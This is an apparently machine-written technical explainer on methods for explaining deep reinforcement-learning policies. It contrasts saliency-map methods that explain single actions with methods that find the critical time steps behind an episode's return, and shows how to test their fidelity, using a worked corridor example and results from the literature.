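# Observation-based and reward-based explanations of deep reinforcement-learning policies, and what each tells developers

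## The two questions: why this action, and which steps decided the result

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Such networks have played Atari games, Go and StarCraft II, and security researchers have trained them to alter malware step by step until a detector no longer catches it. Nobody can tell from a network's weights why it chose an action, which makes faults hard to find and good behaviour hard to trust. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces interest in the field to an explainable-AI project at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The project started with supervised learning and later included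 reinforcement learning.

A developer who watches a robot arm drop a cup might ask why the gripper opened at that instant. That question is about one action and what the camera showed at the time. Or she might ask when the attempt went wrong, which is a question about the whole run and how it ended. These questions call for different methods, which need different access to the agent, and researchers' names for the methods are inconsistent.

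### The agent, the policy and the return

At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, such as a game frame or a list of sensor readings, and chooses an *action*. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, distinguishes the *state*, which is a complete description of the world, from the observation, which may leave things out. Papers on explanation often use "state" for both. This does little harm in a board game where everything is visible, but more for a robot with one camera.

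The *policy*, written π, is the function that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over the available actions. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end; many papers call it a trajectory. The *return* is the total reward of the episode. If the episode lasts T steps and the reward at step t is $r_t$, the return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

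where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum.

Several papers call the return the "final reward", which can be misleading. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) use the phrase in two ways in *EDGE*. In Pong, where they treat only the last step's reward as nonzero, the final reward is the reward at that step. In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart that gives a reward at every step, it is the sum of the rewards over all steps. In both cases, a reward-based explanation has to account for a single number per episode.

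A *value function* is a forecast of the return. The state-value function V gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it goes on following its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

The action-value function Q gives the expected return if the agent takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards:

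$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for an average over the random outcomes and policy actions that might follow. V is therefore the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose. The advantage, Q − V, is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

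*AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a paper on explaining agents in security applications, gives two reasons for caution about using the value functions V and Q as ready-made explanations of a result. First, value functions describe the expected return, whereas a developer investigating a failure has one episode, whose actual return can be very different. For example, a car can enter a junction with a high expected return and still crash. Second, the developer may not have the value function. Deep Q-learning, a common training algorithm, trains a network to estimate Q and then takes the action with the highest estimate, so anyone who has the agent also has Q. Proximal policy optimization, another common algorithm, trains a policy network directly and needs the value function only during training, so people who release such a policy sometimes leave the value function out.

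### What each kind of explanation explains

An *observation-based explanation* treats the policy as a map from one observation to one action:

$$o_t \;\longrightarrow\; \pi(\cdot \mid o_t)$$

An observation-based explanation gives each part of the observation $o_t$ a score for how much it influenced the action at step t. The parts may be pixels, objects on a screen or individual sensor readings. Milani and colleagues point out that this is the setting of supervised learning, with the observation as the input and the action as the label. Researchers could therefore reuse existing methods for image classifiers. When the observation is an image, they usually draw the scores over it as a heat map, called a *saliency map*.

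A *reward-based explanation* starts from a different map, which runs from the whole sequence of steps to the return:

$$(o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T) \;\longrightarrow\; G$$

It scores each time step by how much the return depended on what the agent did there. A step with a high score is a *critical step*. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) defines critical states in nearly the same way, as those where the choice of action has a large impact on the episode's accumulated reward.

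Under that definition, a step is critical if a different action would have made a difference, whether the agent's position is good or terrible. Suppose that the opponent in Pong has just missed the ball. The expected return is high, but nothing the agent does in the next few frames will change the score, so these frames are not critical.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Pong to illustrate the idea. While the ball is travelling towards the opponent, the agent could move at random for several steps without much effect on the result. When the ball is about to reach the agent's own paddle, a random move will probably lose the point. A reward-based explanation should therefore give low scores to the outward flight and a high score to the moment of contact. It would not show whether the policy was tracking the ball or something else on the screen, because each score applies to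 a whole time step. A saliency map could highlight the ball in every frame of the rally, including those where the paddle's movement was irrelevant, so it would not show which steps decided the result.

Yu and colleagues make the same contrast with malware. Their example agent receives the call graph of a malicious program, a diagram of which functions call which, and changes it one step at a time to evade a detector. An explanation of a single action picks out a small part of the graph that led the agent to make that change, but gives little insight into why the altered program finally got past the detector. To understand that, an analyst needs to know which changes mattered, and can then inspect the actions at those steps.

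There is still some slack in "decided the result". Yu and colleagues want the steps that mattered in one given episode. Cheng and colleagues define importance through the policy's expected total reward, which is an average over episodes:

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\right]$$

In their basic model, Guo and colleagues learn one set of step scores for all the episodes they collected, then use correlations between steps to adapt those scores to a single game. The scores for a single episode are probably more useful to a developer investigating one crash, while the average across episodes is more useful for finding where a policy is fragile in general.

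### One idea under several names

Researchers have used different names for the distinction between explaining actions and explaining returns. In 2021 Guo and colleagues called their step scores "strategy-level" explanations and contrasted them with earlier work that linked an action to features of the observation. Two years later Yu and colleagues used "feature-level" and "step-level", which are perhaps the clearest names so far. Cheng and colleagues draw the distinction most explicitly in the related-work section of the StateMask paper, where they sort existing techniques into two classes by objective. "Observation-action-based" methods find the regions of an observation that matter most to the action at one time step, and "state-reward-based" methods find the time steps that most influence the agent's final reward. Observation-based and reward-based explanation, as defined above, are shorter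 names for these two classes.

The later *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) expands the scheme to four levels. Feature-level methods score parts of the observation, and state-level methods score the steps of a trajectory. Dataset-level methods look for the training data that most shaped the policy. Model-level methods make the policy itself readable, for instance by building it as a decision tree. The two added levels help a developer check whether she is asking the right question. If she wants to know which training experiences caused a bad habit, neither a heat map nor a list of critical steps will show this. Where the policy must be transparent throughout, as it may have to be in healthcare, explaining an opaque network after training could be the wrong approach.

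The label "reward-based" has a second meaning. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the field into state-based, reward-based and surrogate explanations. By "reward-based" they mean *reward decomposition*, which splits the expected return into named parts, such as speed and safety, to show what the agent expects to gain from an action. This explains one action by its expected benefits and does not score time steps. Both Guo and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues accordingly group reward decomposition with the methods that explain actions. Milani and colleagues instead put it with EDGE, in a category called "Decompose Reward Function". *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Qing and colleagues, also has a "reward" category, which *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes as typically relying on reward functions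 deliberately designed to be explainable. *BET* (2024) puts EDGE and StateMask under "reward prediction-based methods".

The word "state" is nearly as misleading, and a reader who matches papers by their labels will pair the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues use "state-based" for methods that score the features inside one state, which are observation-based, whereas Cheng, Yu and Xing use "state-level" for methods that score whole time steps, which are reward-based.

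It is safer to ask of any method both what it scores and what the scores are meant to explain, because these can vary separately. Wang and colleagues give the example of a policy that decides how much to irrigate a crop from humidity, crop weight and solar radiation. One of their scores measures how today's humidity affects tomorrow's irrigation. This score spans time steps, but it explains an action rather than the return. They also score features by their effect on Q, but warn that a feature can affect Q without affecting the action. Crop pests, for example, reduce the expected yield but don't change how much water the policy gives. A high score for pests would therefore be accurate about the expected return but misleading about the policy's decision.

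The newest large survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), reviews more than 250 papers, selected through 2024, and reports that researchers have no consensus on a taxonomy. It proposes sorting methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. EDGE falls under sequences and reward decomposition under actions, as they do in this report. The survey counts 54 works that explain an action by the importance of features, but only 13 that explain a sequence by any method, including the search for critical steps. Developers will therefore find far more tools for explaining why an agent took an action than for identifying which steps decided the result. They will also get limited help in choosing among these tools, since only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field compare their explanations with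 those of another method.

### A corridor with a fork

A small invented example makes it possible to check explanations against a known answer. An agent walks down a corridor in three steps.

At step 1, the agent sees a lamp and chooses a gait, fast or slow. It walks fast with probability 0.95 if the lamp is lit and 0.05 if the lamp is off. The gait never affects the return.

At step 2 the corridor forks, and the agent goes left or right. The correct branch gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. An arrow on the wall points to the correct branch, and there may also be a mark on the floor. In training, the mark was present whenever the arrow pointed left and absent whenever it pointed right. The policy learned to follow the mark. It goes left with probability 0.9 if the mark is present and 0.1 if it is absent, wherever the arrow points. The mark is a *shortcut*, a cue that coincided with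 success in training and that the policy uses instead of the intended cue, the arrow.

At step 3 the agent sees a lamp again and chooses a gait by the same rule as at step 1, and the choice again has no effect on the return. Rewards are not discounted, so an episode's return is either 1 or 0.

A developer who had only the trained network would not know any of these probabilities. She could watch an episode in which the agent walks fast, turns left and walks fast again. If she wanted to know why it walked fast at step 1 or turned left at step 2, she would need an observation-based explanation. She would need a reward-based one to learn which of the three steps decided whether the episode returned 1 or 0.

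The methods a developer can use depend on her access to the policy and its data. Some observation-based methods change part of the observation and compare the action probabilities before and after, so they need only a policy that she can query. Others use gradients, so they need access to the network's internals. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* notes that attention-based methods need an attention model trained together with the agent, so she can't use them on a finished policy that lacks one. Among reward-based methods, the one from Guo and colleagues needs only recorded states, actions and rewards, and the one from Yu and colleagues needs only the observations and the final reward. The method from Cheng and colleagues replaces some of the policy's actions with random ones, so it needs to query the policy and run it in its environment. None of these three methods needs the value function,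 although older techniques for finding critical steps do.

| | Observation-based explanation | Reward-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the agent take this action? | Which steps decided the return? |
| What is scored | Each part of one observation | Each time step of an episode |
| Access needed | A policy to query with altered observations; for gradient methods, the network itself | Recorded episodes with their returns, or a policy to query and an environment to run it in; for some methods, V or Q |
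| Typical use | Checking which cues drive a puzzling action | Finding the moments to inspect after a failure |

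## Computing which parts of an observation drove an action

Suppose the corridor agent has just turned left at a fork with a floor mark. The simplest way to find out why is to remove one feature from the observation, run the policy again and see how far the probability of turning left falls:

$$S(f) = \pi(a \mid o) - \pi(a \mid o_{-f})$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took and $o_{-f}$ is the observation without feature $f$. Removing the mark cuts the probability of turning left from 0.9 to 0.1, so the mark scores 0.80. Removing the arrow changes nothing, so the arrow scores 0. At step 1, switching off the lamp cuts the probability of walking fast from 0.95 to 0.05, so the lamp scores 0.90.

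Each score correctly measures how much part of the observation influenced one action, and the pair of scores at the fork reveals the shortcut. But the lamp has the highest score in the episode, even though it has no effect on the return. A developer who scored every step and started with the highest score would investigate the gait before the shortcut.

With a real network, a developer must also choose which step to explain, which of the network's outputs to examine, which method to use, and what to put in place of whatever she removes. She usually picks the step with the puzzling action, but this is more complicated if the agent has memory. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents with a recurrent layer, which carries information over from earlier frames, but altered only the current frame. While positioning its paddle for a winning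 shot, their Pong agent depended on little except the paddle, and hardly on the ball. They attributed this to the game being deterministic, which allowed the agent to learn a fixed routine. The memory may also have already held the ball's course, in which case blurring the ball in one frame would have little effect. Either way, a low score shows only that the policy didn't need to see the feature in the current frame.

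Greydanus and colleagues also tried to measure how much the policy relied on the agent's memory, by shrinking the memory's contents by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball hit the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Which output to explain

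A policy network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Many agents also estimate the expected return, written V for a state or Q for an action taken in a state. The developer can explain the chosen action's probability, all the action scores together, or the estimated return, and the resulting maps can look quite different.

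*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes a network with one branch for the state value V and another for the advantage of each action, and presents a saliency map for each branch. In Enduro, a racing game, the value map highlighted the horizon, where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was nearly blank while the road was clear and lit up when a car was directly in front. The advantage map is therefore the one to use for explaining why the agent swerved.

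A Q-value combines the value of the state, V, with the advantage of the action, and V is usually much larger. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang, Schaul and colleagues found that a trained agent's average state value was about 15, while the average gap between its best and second-best actions was roughly 0.04. A feature that raises every Q-value by 1% therefore adds about 0.15 to the chosen action's Q, nearly four times that gap, without changing which action the agent chooses. As a result, a map of raw Q will mostly show what makes the situation good or bad.

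The corridor example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the developer can compute Q and V exactly from the corridor's rules. She removes the lamp or the mark as before. For the arrow, she considers the same fork with the arrow reversed, which also switches the correct branch.

| Feature changed | Change in chosen action's probability | Change in its exact Q | Change in exact V |
|---|---|---|---|
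| Lamp, step 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor mark, step 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Arrow, step 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

The arrow does not affect the policy, but it alone determines the value of turning left. V depends on both the mark and the arrow, because the agent does well only when they agree. As with the crop pests, only the first column explains the action.

A learned value network might not match any of them. In training, the mark and the arrow always agreed, so the expected return at every fork was 0.9. A network that output 0.9 at every fork would fit that data perfectly, and the mark and the arrow would both score 0 on its value map.

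### Gradients

A gradient method measures how fast an output changes as each input changes. The Jacobian is the full table of these derivatives, one for every pair of output and input. For the two branches of their network, Wang, Schaul and colleagues took absolute values:

$$\left|\nabla_s \hat V(s)\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\nabla_s \hat A(s, a^*)\right|, \quad a^* = \arg\max_a \hat A(s,a)$$

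A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which has one number per pixel. Gradients therefore take the least compute of any way to explain a trained policy, provided the developer has the network's weights.

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but the developer usually wants to know about a large one. Suppose the corridor policy computes each probability with a single logistic unit, fitted to the known values. The derivative of the action probability is then about 0.28 for the lit lamp and 0.40 for the mark, so the mark now ranks first. The lamp has pushed its probability so close to 1 that dimming the lamp slightly hardly matters. If she differentiates the logits instead, she gets 5.9 for the lamp and 4.4 for the mark, so the lamp ranks first again.

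Two variants average the gradient over many inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define both for Q-networks. Smoothed gradients average over noisy copies of the observation. Integrated gradients average along a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x, then multiply by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

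where h is the output to explain. With "everything off" as the baseline, this gives exactly 0.90 for the lamp and 0.80 for the mark, because summing the small changes along the line recovers the whole change. The price is a backward pass for each point on the line, plus the choice of a baseline. Another relative, Grad-CAM, combines gradients with the activations of a convolutional layer, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels.

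Greydanus and colleagues object to plain gradients for a different reason. Changing an image in the direction that alters the output fastest tends to make the image unrealistic, so the map may reflect sensitivity to changes that would never appear in a game frame. They found such maps generally poor and instead used changes that a viewer can interpret.

### Blurring, covering and random masks

Their method blurs a small region of the frame and measures how the outputs change. For a frame I and a location (i, j), the altered frame is

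$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M$$

where A(I) is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a soft round mask centred on (i, j), and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Near the centre the blurred copy takes over, and further out the original survives. The score at that location is half the squared change in the logits, written $\pi_u$, and a parallel formula gives the value map:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac12 \left\| \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \right\|^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12 \left( V(I) - V(I') \right)^2$$

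Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the resulting maps were sharper than those from probabilities. They scored every fifth pixel in each direction and filled in the rest. An 80 × 80 frame therefore requires 256 altered frames instead of 6,400, and a 2,000-frame video requires about half a million network runs. Their agents computed the logits and V in one network, so the same runs produced both maps.

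It helps to have both the policy map and the value map. In Space Invaders, the policy map first highlighted one alien while the value map still highlighted a recently destroyed one. The agent then fired, and the value map shifted to the new target just before the reward arrived. In Breakout, where strong players drill a tunnel through the bricks, the value map showed little activity until the agent began a tunnel, then highlighted that part of the wall for about 70 frames.

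Older methods from image classification work in a similar way. Occlusion covers one patch at a time with a constant colour. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. RISE multiplies the image by N random masks and credits each pixel with the average output when that pixel was visible. In the notation of Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, the RISE score of pixel λ is

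$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where q is the Q-value of the chosen action and p is the probability that a mask cell is visible. Because LIME and RISE hide several regions at once, they can pick up features that matter in combination, which one-at-a-time methods can miss. If the corridor had two floor marks and either one were enough to send the agent left, removing them singly would change nothing and both would score 0.

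### SARFA: separating the chosen action from the rest

The formula for $S_\pi$ counts a change in any action's logit, including actions the agent did not take. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this problem in a chess position where the engine Stockfish traps a rook and a queen by moving a bishop to b6. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight it. They also highlight a black pawn on c6, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive, even though the value of the move to b6 stays the same.

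Their method, SARFA, starts by passing the Q-values through a softmax, so that only differences between actions count:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

where $\hat a$ is the chosen action and s′ is the state with a feature removed. The white queen drops out at this stage, since a loss shared equally by all moves cancels. The pawn doesn't, because a better alternative takes probability away from the chosen move. SARFA therefore compares the relative scores of the other actions before and after the removal. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and turns it into a similarity K between 0 and 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

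$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A developer should use Puri and colleagues' definition of K, because the appendix to the benchmark by Huber and colleagues defines K as the divergence itself, which would reward the side effects that SARFA is meant to penalise.

The agent has only two actions at each step in the corridor. The one "other" action's share of the remainder is therefore always 1, so K = 1 and the penalty never applies. The lamp scores 0.95, the mark 0.89 and the arrow 0.

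The penalty can still be mild with more actions. Suppose there are three actions, and removing a feature lowers the chosen one's probability from 0.8 to 0.5. If the other two remain equally likely, the score is 0.46. If all the remaining probability moves to one of them, the score falls only to 0.40. The softmax also makes SARFA sensitive to the scale of the Q-values. If two actions' Q-values differ by 0.04, as in the Seaquest average, a feature whose removal reversed their order would produce a Δp of just 0.02, and rescaling the map for display would hide how small that change is.

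SARFA seems to work as intended on Atari. Huber and colleagues found no SARFA map that highlighted the score display, although the other methods they tried regularly did. The score shows how the game is going but is little help in choosing the next action.

A map of which features drove an action explains only that action. To show why the agent preferred one action to another, Chen and colleagues computed a map for every action and labeled each feature with the action it supported most. They then predicted that the agent would take the action with the most labels. In Pac-Man, food and ghosts far from the agent received very high scores, so they counted only nearby features or gave them more weight. That rule comes from knowledge of the game and could discard a distant feature that the network uses.

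### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are features and the winnings are the probability of the chosen action. Let v(C) be that probability when the developer keeps only the features in set C and averages over the rest. Feature i receives its average contribution over every order in which the n features could be added:

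$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

This handles the two redundant floor marks, which would share the credit equally. But the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features give about a million sets, so for images the developer has to sample sets or group pixels into objects.

She also has to decide how to average over the missing features, and her choice changes the answer at the fork. Say half of all forks point left. If she draws the missing features independently, the average probability of going left is 0.5. Adding the mark raises it to 0.9 and adding the arrow doesn't change it, so the mark gets 0.40 and the arrow 0. If she instead draws the missing features from training observations that match the features she kept, a left arrow implies a mark. The arrow alone then raises the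 probability to 0.9, so each feature gets 0.20.

The second version is unsuitable for finding shortcuts because it gives half the credit to a cue that the policy ignores. But the first version runs the policy on combinations that never occurred in training, such as a mark with a right-pointing arrow, and a network's response to such inputs can be arbitrary.

*SVERL*, by Beechey and colleagues (2023), extends this idea by analysing Shapley values for both policies and value networks. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* describes it as early work that assumes a known model of how the environment moves from state to state, which developers rarely have. The calculation for a single action above needs only a policy to query and recorded observations, but computing Shapley values for the return, discussed later, requires more than that.

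### Attention and learned masks

Some networks produce a map as part of choosing an action. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent one attention mask for its policy branch and another for its value branch. Each branch computes a grid of features F(s) and a mask M(s) with values between 0 and 1, and passes on their product:

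$$F'(s) = F(s) \cdot M(s)$$

The mask accompanies every action and requires no extra computation. In Seaquest, the policy mask highlighted the oxygen gauge when oxygen was low and the agent headed for the surface, and stopped highlighting it once the gauge was full.

A mask of this kind shows what the network let through, but that may not have changed the action. For example, a corridor agent could give the arrow full attention while its next layer made no use of it. Each grid cell also summarises a patch of the frame and, through the agent's memory, earlier frames, so it corresponds only loosely to the pixels. It therefore makes sense to check attention against an intervention. Mott and colleagues (2019) did this in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* by applying the blur method to their own agent. The agent has several attention heads, each of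 which produces a separate map, and they found that one head affected the policy more while another affected the value estimate more.

VisionMask, the method in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trains a second network to explain a finished agent, which needs no attention of its own. For every possible action i, this network outputs a mask $m_i$ over the frame s. The method keeps what the mask selects and fills the rest with a reference image r:

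$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

It then runs the frozen agent on the masked frames. Writing $z_{ij}$ for the logit of action j when the agent receives $s_i$, and a for the action it originally chose, the main training loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{aj}}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

The left-hand term is small when the mask for a makes the agent choose a over the alternatives. The right-hand term is small when the masks for other actions don't also make the agent choose a. A further loss pushes the agent towards indifference between actions when it receives only what a mask left out. The network could select the whole frame if mask size were unlimited, so a last term keeps the average mask area near a set value. As printed, that term penalises masks that are too small as well as too large, although the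 accompanying text describes only an upper limit. Developers therefore can't infer much from how much of the frame a mask covers.

Training the explainer requires recorded frames (7,754 for Super Mario Bros) and gradients through the agent. Ten passes through that data took 0.68 hours. After training, explaining each frame takes one network run and no further access to the agent's internals. The explainer is specific to one agent, so it has to be retrained whenever the policy is.

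### Access, cost and current use

| Method | Access to the agent | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Network weights | One backward pass |
| Integrated or smoothed gradient | Network weights | One backward pass per sampled input |
| Blur or occlusion | Queries for logits, probabilities or V | One run per location |
| SARFA | Queries for all action scores | One run per location |
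| Shapley values | Queries, plus recorded observations to average over | Up to $2^n$ sets of features; a sample of them in practice |
| Built-in attention | An agent trained with it | None beyond choosing the action |
| VisionMask | Network weights and recorded frames during training | One run of the explainer |

Computing time adds up over an episode. Huber and colleagues limited every method they compared to three seconds per saliency map on one graphics card. At that rate, a 2,000-frame video would take 100 minutes.

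Most of the methods in use are several years old. In their 2025 survey, Cheng, Yu and Xing list the blur method, Jacobians, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and attention as the main ways to explain individual actions. The 2025 version of *Why the Agent Made that Decision* compares VisionMask with the blur method, SARFA, LIME, RISE and a 2022 learned-mask method for image classifiers. The 2026 survey by Saulières also covers work that uses LIME and SHAP, a family of methods for approximating Shapley values. These sources show what researchers publish, which may differ from what developers use.

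### What replaces the removed feature

The scores at the start of this section treated "off" as "missing", but to the corridor policy, a lamp that is off is a signal to walk slowly. If the lamp had been off at step 1, the agent would have walked slowly because of it, yet the lamp would have scored 0, since switching off a feature that is already off changes nothing. Similarly, at a fork with a right-pointing arrow, the agent turns right because there is no mark, and the developer can find that out only by adding one.

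She could instead replace a feature with its average effect over recorded episodes. If the lamp was lit half the time, a lit lamp scores 0.45 and the mark 0.40. If it was lit 90% of the time, the average probability of walking fast is 0.86, and a lit lamp scores 0.09. The mark now has the highest score in the episode, although the policy and the observation are the same.

In images, the choice of replacement is less obvious but matters as much. Huber and colleagues point out that black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so a black patch roughly deletes an object. Against a lighter background, the same patch might look like a new object. Greydanus and colleagues chose blur because a patch of constant colour adds edges that were not in the frame. But blurring a ball leaves it in roughly the same place, so the method measures how much the policy depends on the ball's exact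 position. In chess, removing a piece changes which moves are legal, so Puri and colleagues compare only moves that are legal both before and after.

VisionMask's results also depend on its reference image. In Super Mario Bros, the agent kept its original action on 97.8% of masked frames when the reference was the background, 97.6% with the average colour, 95.9% with black and 94.4% with blur. The background must be chosen for each game, which takes some knowledge of what the frame contains. For Seaquest, it combines an empty sea with the background of the oxygen bar. A plain background can also influence the agent's action. In the corridor, an empty floor would send the agent right nine times out of ten, so it could not serve as the neutral frame that VisionMask's training aims for.

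When Huber and colleagues tuned five methods to work with both black and random replacement, none did well on all their measures. They conclude that researchers have to decide which kinds of change are meaningful for their application. When the features are objects or sensor readings, the easiest change to interpret is replacing a value with another that the agent could encounter, such as a lamp being off instead of on. With pixels, it is safer to compute the map twice, using a different replacement each time, and to distrust any region that stands out in only one of the two maps.

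## Testing an observation-based explanation

Suppose the developer of the corridor agent explains the same left turn with two methods, and one map highlights the arrow while the other highlights the floor mark. This policy follows the mark, so the arrow map is wrong. The developer could still trust the arrow map and dismiss the other as an error, because a person would follow the arrow.

People tend to judge a heat map by whether it highlights what they would have used themselves, but that is weak evidence of what the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how misleading this can be for image classifiers by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps and also highlighted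 parts of the image that seemed relevant to the classification. The problem is probably worse in Atari games, where most things with an edge are objects that matter to the player.

Comparing maps with expert opinion has the same weakness. Puri and colleagues checked their chess maps against the pieces that human experts considered important. Huber and colleagues point out that this measures whether a map matches human reasoning, and the engine may choose its moves differently. The developer instead needs to measure *fidelity*, which is how well the map matches what happens when she changes what it marks as important.

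### Scrambling the network's weights

Everything the agent has learned is in its weights. If the developer replaces them with random numbers and the map stays the same, the map can't depend on anything the agent learned.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights layer by layer, from the output to the input, and compared the map after each step with the original. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random, so a developer can't use such a method to find faults in a network.

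The result for integrated gradients was less clear-cut. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately, but the correlation between their absolute values stayed high. The outline persisted because the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline, $x_i - b_i$, so a pixel that equals the baseline scores 0 whatever the network computes. If the baseline and the game's background are both black, only the objects can have nonzero scores, even if the agent is untrained. Comparing signed scores numerically is therefore more reliable than comparing the pictures by eye.

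Huber and colleagues ran the same check on perturbation maps for four Atari agents, using 1,000 states from each game. Most methods passed. The exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. But scoring only the change in the chosen action, instead of in all the actions together, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

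A short calculation suggests why. Let h be the features in the last hidden layer and W the output weights, so that the logits are Wh plus a constant. If blurring a region changes the features by Δh, the blur score is ½‖WΔh‖². With m actions and independent random weights of mean 0 and variance σ², the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12 \|W \Delta h\|^2\right] = \tfrac12\, m\, \sigma^2\, \|\Delta h\|^2$$

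This depends only on how far the features moved. The blur map therefore largely shows where blurring disturbs the network, regardless of how the output layer responds. The signed change in the chosen action's logit is more specific, because it depends on whether Δh raises or lowers that logit.

The results also depend on the similarity measure. When the weights were randomized, LIME's maps barely changed on a measure that compares the edges in two pictures. Huber and colleagues attribute this to LIME dividing a given frame into the same patches every time, which keeps the borders between patches in the same place.

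A method can pass this test without explaining the agent's choices. Huber and colleagues use the test only to identify methods that don't work at all. For example, a map of the estimated return would pass because it changes with the weights, but it wouldn't explain why the agent turned left.

### Deleting and restoring the highest-scored regions

The developer can next check whether the high-scoring regions have large effects. In a deletion test, she removes regions from the frame, starting with the highest-scored, and records how quickly the probability of the original action falls. In an insertion test, she starts from a blank frame and restores the regions in the same order. The area under the probability curve summarises each test, and a larger area is better for insertion.

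At a corridor fork with a left arrow and a mark, the policy turns left with probability 0.1 when the frame is blank. Restoring the mark first raises the probability to 0.9, and restoring the arrow then doesn't change it. Restoring the arrow first leaves it at 0.1 until the mark is restored. The area under the probability curve is 0.7 for the mark map and 0.3 for the arrow map, so the mark map correctly scores higher, although it had looked like an error.

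The test is useless at a fork with a right arrow and no mark. The policy already gives the right turn a probability of 0.9 when the frame is blank, so every possible map gets an area of 0.9.

The developer also has to decide what to measure. A 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues describes a common approach in which researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops. They may also remove the other features and check that performance hardly changes. For a map that explains one action, the developer should measure the change in that action instead of performance. The corridor's lamp never affects the return, so a map that correctly marked the lamp as critical would fail a performance test.

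Huber and colleagues chose insertion because they thought deletion too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps in the first place. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, and filled the hidden pixels with either black or random values. They also scored randomly generated maps, to see what a method could achieve by chance. These are their average scores in Pac-Man when they measured the advantage of the chosen action:

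| Map | Hidden pixels black | Hidden pixels random |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA, computed with black patches | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, computed with blur | About the same as a random map | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

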